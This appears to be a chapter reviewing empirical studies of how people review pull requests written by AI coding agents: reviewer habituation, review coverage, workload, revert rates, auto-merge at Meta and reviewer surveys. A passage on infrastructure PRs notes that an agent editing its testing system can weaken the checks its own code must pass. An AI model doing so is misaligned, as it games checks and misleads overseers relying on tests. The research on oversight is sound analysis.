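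Most studies use a smaller part of AIDev, with 33,596 PRs from 2,807 repositories that have more than 100 stars (a rough measure of popularity). AIDev includes three kinds of review record for these PRs: 28,875 verdicts, in which a reviewer approves the PR, requests changes or only comments; 19,450 inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code; and 39,122 discussion comments about the PR as a whole. Bots wrote many of these. If a maintainer reads every line and then merges the PR without approving it or commenting, these records won't include that review.

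*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains that AIDev recognises an agent's PR by its bot account, by labels that the agent's platform adds or by information in the commits (the saved changes that make up a PR). If an engineer copies an agent's code into a PR without leaving such traces, the PR looks human-written. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, notes that many agent PRs appear under the account of a developer who works on the project, so the PR's official author may be the first person who needs to check it.

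### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, used AIDev to follow individual reviewers from January to July 2025. They kept the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten agent PRs, who submitted 11,429 reviews in total, with a median of 17 each. To compare early reviews with later ones by the same people, Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in date order, divided them into tenths, and pooled each tenth across reviewers.

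| | First tenth of each reviewer's reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the PR | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of inline comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

More than half of the reviews were comments with neither verdict, so the low approval rates don't mean that reviewers turned most PRs down.

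The rise of 14.5 percentage points compares the two extremes. When Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an early and a late half, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. This increase is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.000001), but only about 52% of reviewers approved more often in the late half, while 28% approved less often and 20% did not change.

The median time from the opening of a PR to a review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the early half to 13.5 hours in the late half. That time includes waiting, so it doesn't show whether reviewers spent longer on the code.

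The finding is mainly about Copilot. Codex wrote 65% of the PRs in the popular repositories and Copilot only 15%, but 241 of the repeat reviewers had reviewed Copilot's PRs at least five times, compared with 51 for Codex. Approval of Copilot's PRs rose by 9.1 points (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 12.3). The changes for Devin, Codex and Cursor were smaller and could have been due to chance.

### General leniency, time and PR size

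To check whether these reviewers were becoming more lenient with everyone, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written PRs from the same repositories. In January, reviewers approved agent PRs less often than human ones (30.7% compared with 37.8%). By June, they approved agent PRs about 10 points more often than human ones, because the approval rate for agent PRs had risen while the rate for human PRs had fallen to 29.1%. The human rate fell further to 22.2% in July, but that figure came from only 207 reviews.

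Reviewers therefore seem unlikely to have become more lenient in general. Copilot's code could still have improved, which would raise approval of its PRs but not of anyone else's. Approval of human-written PRs may have fallen because teams began giving agents their routine work, so the PRs that people still wrote by hand were harder on average. The comparison is also between the two groups of PRs as a whole, because too few people reviewed both kinds throughout the period to compare how each reviewer treated them.

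Yu and colleagues then tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the passage of time. For each of 343 reviewers, they fitted a statistical model that predicted approval from the date and the number of PRs the person had already reviewed. More experience went with more approvals for 65% of reviewers, while later dates did so for only 46%. But a person's experience and the date always increase together, and about 17 reviews per person are very few for separating their effects.

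PR size did not explain the rise, as the median number of changed lines stayed about the same from month to month. The work could still have become easier in other ways, since changes of the same length can differ in subtlety and correctness.

### Trust, workload or habituation

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned that the agents deserved more trust. They may have had more work than they could handle and let PRs through. Or they may have become habituated and looked less carefully, whether or not the code had improved. Unlike the vigilance decrement, which appears within half an hour, habituation could build up over months.

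Yu and colleagues favour habituation under a growing workload over trust in the agents as the explanation for rising approval rates, mainly because of how reviewers' commenting changed. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose approval rate hardly changed wrote about as many as before. Yu and colleagues argue that if reviewers had simply come to trust the agents, they would have approved more PRs but inspected them just as closely.

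However, well-founded trust should also lead to less checking, as Moray and Inagaki argued, so it could explain the fall in comments too.

The fall in comments may also largely reflect the rise in approvals, because someone who approves a PR usually has little left to ask for. Suppose that approvals never came with inline comments. The 72% of early reviews that were not approvals must then have averaged 1.40 comments each to produce the overall average of 1.01. In the last tenth, 58% of reviews were not approvals, so the same rate would give an overall average of 0.81, close to the actual 0.79. Some approvals do come with comments, so this calculation is rough, but it shows that reviewers could have written fewer comments overall without becoming less thorough about the PRs they did not approve.

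Better code would also raise this approval rate, even if reviewers read it just as carefully. If a reviewer sends a PR back twice and then approves it, one of her three reviews is an approval, or 33%. If she sends the next PR back only once before approving it, one of her two reviews is an approval, or 50%.

The evidence for workload is weak too. Longer waits are consistent with a growing queue, but Yu and colleagues did not measure how many other PRs each reviewer had. They also found almost no relationship between how long a PR waited and whether the reviewer approved it. A better test would compare the same person's reviews in busy and quiet weeks.

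Reviewers may also have become better at using agents. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Copilot opens a PR after a maintainer assigns it an issue, so the person who reviews the code may well have chosen the task. With practice, people can learn which tasks suit an agent and how to describe them. This would raise approval rates for several agents at once as reviewers gained experience. Approval rates among people who reviewed more than one agent roughly fit this pattern, rising by 9 to 10 points each for Codex, Copilot and Devin.

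To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to know how many of the approved PRs were faulty at the beginning and at the end. Yu and colleagues did not measure this, and they acknowledge that more approvals would be reasonable if the agents improved. The agents were updated during those seven months, and they have improved far more since the data end in July 2025. Today's reviewers therefore have more reason to trust the agents, but they also see fewer faults, which makes it harder to stay alert.

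### Looking for habituation in the wording of comments

If reviewers were paying less attention, their comments might have become vaguer or more repetitive. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) looked for this in 10,104 inline comments by the same group of reviewers. It measured how varied the vocabulary was, how predictable the words were, how often comments referred to specific code, and whether they asked a question or proposed an action.

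None of the four measures declined steadily as reviewers gained experience. The share of comments that asked or proposed something was 73% in the first tenth and 71% in the last, a difference that could be chance. Average comment length went from 17.6 words to 17.5. Reviewers were leaving fewer comments, but their comments were about as long and as specific as before.

They did find a weaker sign of change with sentence embeddings, which turn each comment into a list of numbers so that comments with similar meanings have similar numbers. Each reviewer's later comments differed from their earlier ones by more than if the same comments had been shuffled at random (an average distance of 0.444 compared with 0.330). But different reviewers' comments changed in different directions. The subject of the work may explain much of this, since someone who reviews a login page in March and a payment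 system in June will write about different things.

Yu and colleagues also trained a small model to tell early comments from late ones using these distances. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing "late". They suggest using embeddings to monitor reviewers for habituation. However, the model only learned to recognise late comments, and nobody has shown that late comments are more careless than early ones.

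The follow-up also undermines the case for using reviewers' language as an early warning. Changes in approval rates tended to come before changes in how specifically reviewers referred to code, with little sign of the reverse. Because both studies used the same 11,429 reviews, the follow-up doesn't independently confirm the rise in approvals. It has no data on defects either.

### Why "61% of AI PRs get no review" misleads

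Another widely repeated result comes from *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), which found that 61% of the agent PRs in AIDev's popular repositories had no recorded review by a person or an AI. Another 23% had only AI comments, so 84% had no recorded human participation. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites the 61% as the share without a record of human review, but that figure leaves out the PRs with only AI comments.

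Neither figure measures how often people looked at the code. Duma and colleagues counted every PR without comments as unreviewed, and they warn that this includes silent approvals. They also appear to have left out the verdicts and inline comments, because the total they analysed, 39,122, is exactly the number of discussion comments in AIDev. If so, they would have counted even a PR with an approval and detailed inline comments as unreviewed unless someone had also commented in the general discussion.

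The figure also needs a comparison with human-written PRs. Duma and colleagues made one using only repositories that had both AI-written and human-written PRs. The table gives shares of all PRs, reviewed or not.

| Recorded review | AI PRs, all popular repositories | AI PRs, repositories with both kinds | Human PRs, repositories with both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| AI only | 23% | 41% | 35% |
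| Human and AI | 12% | 24% | 14% |
| Human only | 4% | 6% | 17% |

In the same repositories, AI PRs were slightly more likely than human ones to have a recorded review. People took part in about 30% of AI PRs and 31% of human ones. The 61% comes mostly from the other repositories, where 74% of AI PRs had no recorded review. Some of those projects may have had nobody else to review the code. In *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, Raida and Hou (2026) found that projects with one to five contributors averaged 50 agent PRs each in three months, while larger ones averaged about six.

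The kind of review differed much more than the amount. Among PRs with any recorded review, people were the only commenters on 8% of AI PRs and 25% of human PRs. About a quarter of the human comments on AI PRs were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human PRs. The person giving an instruction may have read the code closely or not at all. The remaining human comments, which Duma and colleagues call human review, include short messages such as "thanks" as well as detailed criticism.

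Raida and Hou used the same popular repositories but found people involved in most agent PRs, apparently because they also counted anyone who merged or closed a PR or changed its code. In 78.9% of the 25,264 PRs they studied, one person both reviewed the agent's work and committed code, while 11.3% involved two or more people. The same dataset can therefore be read as showing that people ignore most agent PRs or that someone handles nearly all of them, depending on whether merging a PR counts as overseeing it.

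### What people write when they review an agent

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared 278,790 inline review conversations from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. Only 6,519 conversations, or 2.3%, began with a person reviewing an agent's code. More than half began with an AI reviewer commenting on a person's code. Zhong and colleagues identified the code's author by the account that opened the pull request, so some of the code they counted as human-written probably came from agents.

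A language model sorted the comments into the categories that Bacchelli and Bird had used at Microsoft. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their opening comments were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something. For agents' code, the share was 17%, and reviewers more often just told the agent what to change. They may have understood the code already, or seen little point in asking an agent for its reasons. Either way, the PR page has less explanation for the next engineer to read.

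Conversations about agents' code were 11.8% longer on average, though not always productive. In one, an agent offered to move part of a change into a separate PR, and the reviewer then discovered that it could not create one.

Zhong and colleagues also report that 47.6% of conversations about human-written code led to a related change at the first stage, without any exchange with an AI, compared with 17.5% for agents' code. About two thirds of the conversations about agents' code continued beyond that stage, and the 17.5% excludes any changes that came later, so it does not mean that agents ignored most human comments. Among the conversations about agents' code that ended at the first stage, roughly half led to a change, similar to the rate for human-written code.

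Authors adopted 56.5% of the code changes that human reviewers suggested and 16.6% of those that AI reviewers suggested. But AI reviewers made more than three times as many suggestions, so authors adopted about 14,500 from each group. A suggestion can be correct even if nobody adopts it, so the percentages measure usefulness to authors better than they measure accuracy.

Reviewers of agents' code still draw on what they know about the rest of the project. Farrag collected newer PRs, up to the end of September 2026, and examined 92,042 inline comments on agents' work. In 6.5% of them, the reviewer named existing code outside the change. For instance, one reviewer pointed an agent to a better function in a file the agent had not touched. The true share is probably higher because the automatic method misses many such references. Comments on human PRs showed a similar pattern. The records can't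 show how often reviewers should have made such a comment but didn't.

### Newer records show more coverage and fewer comments per line

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) examined the PR histories of 2,860 repositories that used both agents and human authors, and found that human review of agent PRs became more common. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent PRs had no human review. By February 2026, about 12% had none, slightly below the 14% for human PRs. The median time to merge an agent PR also grew, from about 20 minutes to two or three hours.

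Agarwal and colleagues describe this as the opposite of the habituation that Yu and colleagues reported, but both findings can be true because Agarwal and colleagues measured whether any review took place, while Yu and colleagues measured what reviewers decided. A project may start requiring someone to look at every agent PR while the people who look become quicker to approve.

The newer figure also includes people who reviewed the work of their own agents. Averaged across projects over the whole period, the person who invoked the agent was the only human reviewer for 40.1% of agent PRs. Another 25.4% had a review involving somebody else, about half the 48.0% rate for human PRs. Agent PRs had more independent review than human PRs, at 65.5%, only if the person who invoked the agent counts as an independent reviewer. That person has a stake in finishing the task, so 25.4% is the better measure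 of peer review.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined projects that build AI, comparing PRs merged in early 2024 with those merged in the nine months to June 2026. It used 54,000 to 162,000 merged PRs per quarter. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of PRs with no detected AI use, the same as before agents became common. The rate for PRs with detected AI use was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. Among accounts that used automation to submit 300 or more PRs in a quarter, the review rate was below 30%.

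Human comments per thousand lines fell much further, to 36% of the early-2024 level for PRs with detected AI use and 46% for the rest. Meanwhile, the median regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code, so reviewers may have been writing about as many comments as before, spread over far more lines. A heavier workload would explain the decline more simply than habituation to AI would, especially since comments also became sparser on PRs with no sign of AI. However, some of those PRs must contain undetected AI code, since Bodkin and colleagues could trace AI use in only 17% of PRs by the end. The decline supports their case for audits that test whether engineers understand their own projects, but they call it only suggestive of reduced attention.

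High average coverage can also hide gaps where mistakes do the most harm. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) examined PRs that change both a program and the system that tests and releases it. Between 43% and 56% of such PRs by agents were merged with no recorded human review. Among contributors from outside a project, a PR by an agent had 63.7% lower odds of human review than one by a person. For example, if people reviewed 80% of the human PRs, they would review about 59% of the agents' PRs. An agent that edits the testing system can weaken the checks its own code has to pass, so passing tests are poor evidence that such a PR was safe to merge unread.

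## Company records of review load, depth and defects

Public repositories rarely show how much other work a reviewer had, or how a change performed once people were using it. Companies can count every engineer's pull requests, see who uses AI tools and monitor the finished software. The most detailed company study covers 28 months at one firm, during which the number of pull requests per engineer doubled. Reviewers commented on a much smaller share of them, but the share of changes that the company later undid did not rise.

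### An order to double merged PRs

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured in merged PRs per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records to follow 802 developers and 196,212 PRs from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers agreed not to name the company, and none of its employees took part in the analysis.

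The company put no limit on the use of AI coding tools. Its spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. By then about 90% of PRs carried the company's label for AI-written code, up from almost none before the order.

Output doubled in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 PRs a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median PR also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, even though a target like this tempts people to split their work into smaller PRs. Reviewers therefore faced more and larger PRs. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain that He et al. linked to AI use.

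### How much of the increase came from AI

Output could have risen for reasons other than AI, such as pressure from the new target. Comparing AI users with non-users would not show whether AI was the cause, because the early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues. The researchers therefore used a method called staggered difference-in-differences.

Suppose a developer starts using AI in October and goes from 20 to 26 PRs a month (up 30%), while colleagues whose AI use didn't change go from 20 to 22 (up 10%). The method assumes that the developer's count would also have risen by 10% without AI, so the estimated effect of AI is the remaining increase, about 18% (1.3 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 1.18). The design is "staggered" because developers started using AI in different months, and each developer's output is compared before and after their own start date.

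The assumption can fail if developers were already speeding up before they adopted AI, but He and colleagues found no such trend. It can also fail if people changed other habits in the month they started using it. Almost everyone had adopted AI by early 2026, which also left few non-users for comparison.

The main estimate is that AI, at April 2026 levels of use, raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. Only about 12% came as an immediate jump. The rest grew with accumulated use, and that part is less certain because productive developers also accumulate use faster. Two stricter versions of the method put the average effect of adoption at about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level.

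None of these estimates covers review. All the developers got automated review at about the same time, around the date of the order, so there was no group without it to compare them with. The review figures below are simple comparisons over time, and other changes at the company could have contributed to them.

### Twice as many PRs per reviewer

Compared with early 2025, the company had 3.1 times as many PRs and 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number of PRs per reviewer roughly doubled.

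The share of PRs with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a substantive review (one with a human comment) fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% of PRs to 84%. The table applies the human-review shares to a hypothetical 100 PRs at the start and the corresponding 310 at the end. Silent approvals are all human reviews minus the substantive ones.

| Human review | Share before | Share after | Before, of 100 PRs | After, of 310 PRs |
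|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive review | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval only | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

The number of substantive reviews went up, even though their share almost halved. There were 65 for every 39 before, but also 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number per person stayed nearly the same (about 43 for every 39 before). Silent approvals per person almost doubled. The company's records for individual reviewers are consistent with this rough calculation. The median reviewer commented on about three PRs a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled.

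These reviewers kept commenting, but they seem to have had time for only a fixed number of careful reviews. The additional PRs got either an approval without a comment or no human review. In open source, by contrast, Yu and colleagues found fewer comments per review as reviewers gained experience. The pattern here suggests that workload mattered more than habituation, although both could have contributed.

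Silent approvals are also hard to interpret here because most PRs already had comments from an AI reviewer. If the AI had pointed out the unclear names and missing checks, a person reading just as carefully would have had less to add.

PRs that did get a substantive review moved slowly. He and colleagues measured the time within which 90% of PRs were finished. For PRs with a substantive review, this was about 63 hours before the surge, 114 at its peak and still 73 in 2026. For all merged PRs, it peaked near 66 hours and then fell, because the company kept up by letting more PRs skip substantive review rather than by reviewing faster.

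*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that PRs per developer at Meta rose 51% in a year and that the amount of code in each more than doubled, which implies about three times as much code per developer. The share of PRs reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting. Adding AI reviewers may not help. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study at a large multinational company, found no correlation between adopting AI review and having less trouble keeping up with reviews.

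### Reviewers did not single out AI-written code

Reviewers might have been approving AI-written code with little scrutiny while checking human-written code as carefully as before. He and colleagues tested this by comparing pull requests with and without the AI label from the same author in the same month, adjusting for size.

After the order, AI-authored PRs were about as likely as others to get a human review. They drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging, but didn't go through more rounds of revision. If anything, people spent slightly more effort on them. This fits the experiments with provenance labels, where reviewers were on average no more lenient towards AI.

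The fall in coverage therefore seems to have affected all kinds of PR. AI probably contributed to it mainly by increasing the number of PRs. The comparison is limited because the researchers don't know how the company decided which PRs to label, and because few unlabelled PRs were left to compare towards the end.

### The revert rate stayed flat

If reviewers had been catching many serious faults, more of those faults should have reached the product as changes got less review, and the company should have had to undo or repair more changes. He and colleagues looked for both reversals and repairs.

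Reverts declined slightly as a share of all PRs. At April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer made about 1.4 times as many reverts but 1.8 times as many PRs overall.

To look for repairs, He and colleagues checked whether the author of a merged PR soon opened a bug fix in the same repository. Within a week, authors did so 5.3 percentage points more often after an AI-authored PR than after other PRs. But they also opened PRs for new features 4.8 points more often, which suggests they were simply busier. After further adjustment, the two increases differed by 0.3 points, which could easily be chance.

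He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but say they cannot rule out slower or less visible harms. The result has at least four possible explanations, which could all be partly true.

### Review may have caught few faults of this kind

Human reviewers may never have prevented many reverts. Beller and colleagues found that review of human-written code mainly made it easier to read and maintain. If a team lost those benefits, its code would be harder to change and fewer people would understand it, but neither problem would cause many reverts within a few months.

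Fewer substantive reviews might raise the number of reverts only slightly. Substantive reviews fell by 18 for every 100 PRs. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one in ten of the missing reviews would have stopped a functional fault, and that the company reverts one in five of the faulty changes it merges. The missing reviews would then add 1.8 faults per 100 PRs but only 0.36 reverts. A modest improvement in the code, or a change in how teams repair mistakes, could completely hide the extra reverts.

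### AI review may have taken over

Automated review spread as human review declined, so it may have caught defects that people no longer did. The records don't show whether it did, because He and colleagues did not measure what the AI reviewers found. In the Django experiment described earlier, even the best settings rejected only about half of the wrong patches, but a hurried human reviewer might miss just as many.

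Meta's records seem to be stronger evidence. Its RADAR system puts PRs through automatic checks, including a risk score and an AI reviewer. If a PR passes, RADAR can merge it without waiting for a person. By the time Adams and colleagues described the system, it had reviewed more than 535,000 PRs and merged more than 331,000. PRs that RADAR reviewed had one-third the revert rate of other PRs and one-fiftieth the rate of production incidents (failures in the live service).

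But RADAR handles PRs that Meta has selected because they are unlikely to cause trouble. As an example, Adams and colleagues say the 10% of PRs with the highest risk scores might include 60% of those that cause incidents. That group would have six times the average incident rate (60 ÷ 10), and the remaining 90% would have 0.44 times the average (40 ÷ 90). The first rate is 13.5 times the second, before any review. RADAR applies stricter limits than those in this example and excludes some sensitive code, so selection could account for much of the fiftyfold difference.

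These figures suggest that a company can find a large group of changes that are fairly safe to merge without a human reviewer. They don't show that AI review works as well as human review on the same changes. Meta could test that by randomly assigning eligible PRs to AI or human review.

### The code may have improved

Agents may also have been writing better code by 2026, or testing it more thoroughly, which could offset weaker review, as in the earlier example where fewer faults got through after the fault rate fell. AI use at the company was also associated with 44% more PRs in repositories created since 2022, compared with a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. If changes to newer code are less likely to break something, that would also lower the revert rate.

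Bug fixes fit this explanation less well, because they grew faster than any other kind of work, to 2.6 times their earlier number per developer at April 2026 levels of AI use. Engineers may have used AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, or they may have been repairing new ones. He and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they did not have the company's issue tracker. They also sorted PRs mainly by title, and AI tools write more uniform titles than people do, so some of the growth may only reflect clearer labelling.

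### The measures may be too coarse

The flat revert rate is also weaker evidence than it appears. It is the share of PRs that are reverts, and because He and colleagues did not trace each revert to the change it undid, it does not show how often people reverted AI-authored code.

Teams may also revert less because agents have made repairs faster. When a fix took an afternoon to write, undoing the faulty change was often the quickest way to restore a service. If an agent can write the fix in ten minutes, an engineer may prefer to keep the change and repair it. That would lower the revert rate without reducing the number of faults, and it would be consistent with the growth in bug fixes.

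The test for follow-up fixes could easily miss a small rise in genuine repairs because it also counts unrelated fixes. For about 45% of all merged PRs, the author opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week, and most of those fixes probably had nothing to do with the PR. The test also misses repairs by colleagues and faults that take longer than two weeks to surface.

The study's methods support this explanation more directly than the other three. The results make a collapse in quality unlikely, but they can't show that the lost reviews were worthless. A company could find out more by having experts look for faults in a random sample of silently approved PRs from before and after the change, then comparing how many faults reviewers missed in each period.

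### What reverts missed in AI-written C++

AI-written code can cause problems even when it is rarely reverted, according to a study of a much larger company. In *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026) analysed a year of records ending in April 2026. The researchers work at Google but describe the company only as one whose products billions of people use daily. The company's editing tools record, as code is written, whether AI or a person produced each piece of text, which is more reliable than a label someone adds later.

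The records cover 3.52 million changes in all languages. AI's share of the code rose from 29% to 69% over the year. The detailed analysis covers a smaller sample of C++ changes.

| Measure | AI-written C++ compared with human-written |
|---|---|
| Review comments | 1.39 times |
| Threads that must be resolved before merging | 1.92 times |
| Review rounds | 1.24 times |
| Time to merge | 1.19 times |
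| Failed builds | about 1.3 times |
| Errors found by tools that watch the program run | about 1.3 times |
| Reverts | about 0.9 times |

The review figures are not adjusted for the size of the change. The median AI-written change had 89 lines and the median human-written one had 33, so AI-written changes got more comments in total but probably fewer per line. The difference in blocking threads is harder to explain by size alone, because AI-written changes had almost twice as many blocking threads but 39% more comments. However, a larger change also has more places where a reviewer could raise a serious objection.

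Tran and colleagues also compared warnings from static analysis, in which a program inspects code without running it. AI-written code had about 6% fewer warnings per line about correctness and safety, but 23% more about wasted computing resources and 8% more about maintainability. Most of the excess came from badly declared links to other files and from copying data where the code could have passed the original.

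Those habits appear to have cost money. Tran and colleagues compared functions (named blocks of code) written mostly by AI with functions written mostly by people, matched for how much they had been edited. By early 2026, computing use had grown to about 1.31 times its starting level for the AI group and 1.25 times for the human group. Memory use had grown to nearly 1.36 and 1.25 times, respectively. Relative to starting levels, the AI group's computing use ended about 5% higher than the human group's, and its memory use about 8% higher.

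Companies don't usually revert a change because it uses slightly too much memory, so even tracking the revert rate for longer wouldn't reveal the extra memory use. The lower revert rate might mean that reviewers and automatic checks caught the worst faults, as Tran and colleagues believe. It could also mean that people gave AI the safer tasks, since nobody assigned the work at random.

Tran and colleagues found no clear link between how long reviewers spent, or how many rounds they required, and whether inefficient AI-written code survived review. They concluded that reviewers struggle to catch these inefficiencies however deeply they review. It is also possible that harder code gets longer reviews and contains more inefficiencies, which would hide any benefit of the extra time.

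Correcting the code before review may work better. When the researchers had a model rewrite 50 functions and told it which inefficiencies to avoid, warnings fell from 1.26 per function to 1.12, compared with 1.28 in the original versions written by people. The feedback also improved the score for actual computing and memory use, although the rewritten functions still did worse on average than the originals. The year's records mix several generations of models, and newer ones may write less wasteful code.

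### More code, but not many more releases

If people can't review code as fast as AI writes it, much of the extra code may never reach users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the gain from AI reaches finished software. They used public GitHub activity and Microsoft's records of tool use for more than 100,000 developers. They matched each new AI user with a developer who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, when fewer people had AI tools.

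The table shows the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after people adopted each kind of tool. The three kinds are autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone and open their own PRs. The total is the sum of the three effects.

| Output | Autocomplete | Agent working alongside | Agent working alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
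| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| PRs opened | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 31% |

The headline comparison of about 180% more commits with 30% more releases somewhat overstates the gap, because the commit total includes agents working alone and the release total doesn't. Without those agents, the increases would be about 145% and 31%.

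The commit figures may also be too high, since people tend to adopt new tools when they are busy. Developers who adopted Docker, which does not use AI, also made 23% more commits in the long run. Releases are a crude measure of output, because a release with ten new features counts the same as one with a single fix. Developers could be shipping considerably more software in only slightly more releases.

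Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. Two numbers describe it. The first, θ, is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when its input rises by 1%. The second, σ, measures how easily extra input can take the place of human effort. When σ is below 1, the two are complements, so more of one is of limited use without more of the other. In that case, even unlimited input can multiply a stage's output by no more than:

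Maximum = (1 − θ)^(σ ÷ (σ − 1))

The autocomplete results fit best with θ at about 0.75 and σ at about 0.25. The maximum is then 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59, so an endless supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only about 59% if people put in no more effort there. This figure is more an illustration than a measurement, because the model assumes the same θ and σ at every stage and uses results for a single tool.

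### How much of the gap is due to review

Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, reports that the researchers attribute the gap to unchanged human processes, and gives reviewing changes and launching apps as examples. Review probably accounts for some of the gap, since Chen and Stratton found that reviews took longer after firms adopted agents. But Demirer and colleagues counted pull requests when developers opened them, and did not separately measure how long review took or how many it stopped.

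In their figures for agents working alongside a developer, the gain falls from 109% for commits to 65% for PRs and 20% for releases. About half of that fall happens before anyone opens a PR for a colleague to check, so peer review can explain roughly half of it at most. The developer's own review of the agent's code could explain part of the earlier half, as could the work of combining scattered commits into a coherent change.

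Besides review, the later half includes testing the combined changes, deciding what belongs in a release and choosing when to publish it. Many public projects have only one or a few contributors, so there may be no colleague whose review could cause a delay. Since 2025, the number of merged PRs on public GitHub has risen well above its earlier trend, so review has not kept the additional code out.

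Finished software may still fail to find users because people don't want it or can't find it, and faster review would not change that. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before spring 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not grow. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%.

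The company with the doubling order merged about a third of its PRs without a human reviewer and met its target two months early. He and colleagues had no record of what the company released, so they could not tell whether its customers got twice as much useful software.

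## Surveys of how reviewers decide to approve AI-written code

Company records show that a reviewer approved a change, but not what convinced her it was safe, so researchers have to ask reviewers. The answers are easier to follow with a particular change in mind.

### A review of a payment change

Suppose the hotel-booking site sometimes loses its connection to the company that charges guests' cards. When this happens, the guest sees an error and has to start again. An engineer asks a coding agent to fix the problem. The agent makes the site repeat a failed payment request up to three times, and the change passes all the tests.

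The reviewer starts with what the change is meant to do. According to the PR's description, the hotel should no longer lose a booking because of a brief connection fault. The description doesn't mention that each guest must pay only once, because everyone at the company takes that for granted.

Next she works through the critical cases, where a mistake would do real harm. If the request never reached the payment company, the site should try again. But the charge may have gone through and only the reply been lost. The site gets the same connection error in both cases, and if it resends the request in the second, the guest pays twice. *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, a guide from the online payment company Stripe, calls this kind of error an "ambiguous failure".

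She then reads the tests to find out why they missed the problem. They use a mock, which is a simulated payment service. The mock fails twice without charging anyone and then succeeds. It never simulates a charge that goes through but whose reply is lost, so the tests can't detect a double charge. Agents may make such gaps more common. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports that, in more than 1.2 million commits from 2025, coding agents were more likely than other authors to add mocks to tests, though it did not assess whether those mocks hid faults.

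In the surrounding code, she sees that each of the site's refund requests carries an idempotency key, a unique label for one intended operation. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that repeating a request with the same key returns the first result without performing the operation again. The agent's code sends no key. Where the agent adds one also matters, because code that made a new key for every attempt would still charge the guest twice.

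Finally, she runs the code with the mock changed to take the payment, lose the reply and recognise repeated keys. The agent's version produces two charges. After the agent revises it to reuse one key for all three attempts, it produces only one.

### What reviewers accept as proof

Md Shamimur Rahman and colleagues at the University of Saskatchewan surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries, about half of whom had reviewed more than 40 AI-authored PRs. Their paper, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (October 2026), compares how each person answered matching questions about human-written and AI-authored PRs.

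Almost 65% of respondents initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human-authored ones, 24% trusted both equally, and 11% trusted the AI-authored ones more. Trust typically dropped by one point on a five-point scale, and the drop was about the same for experienced and inexperienced reviewers. Respondents also described different standards of proof.

| Answer | Human-written PRs | AI-authored PRs |
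|---|---|---|
| **What most often makes them approve** | | |
| They can reason through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| **What they do if they can't verify one part in time** | | |
| Block approval until someone resolves the doubt | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |

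About half of the respondents gave the same standard of proof for both kinds of PR, so the shift comes from the other half.

Reviewers relied less on tests as a reason to approve AI-written code than human-written code, but they used tests more while checking it. When the code had complicated logic, 65% would run or inspect the tests of an AI-authored PR, compared with 52% for a human-written one. The payment example shows why both answers make sense, since reading the tests revealed which failure the agent had left out, but their passing proved very little.

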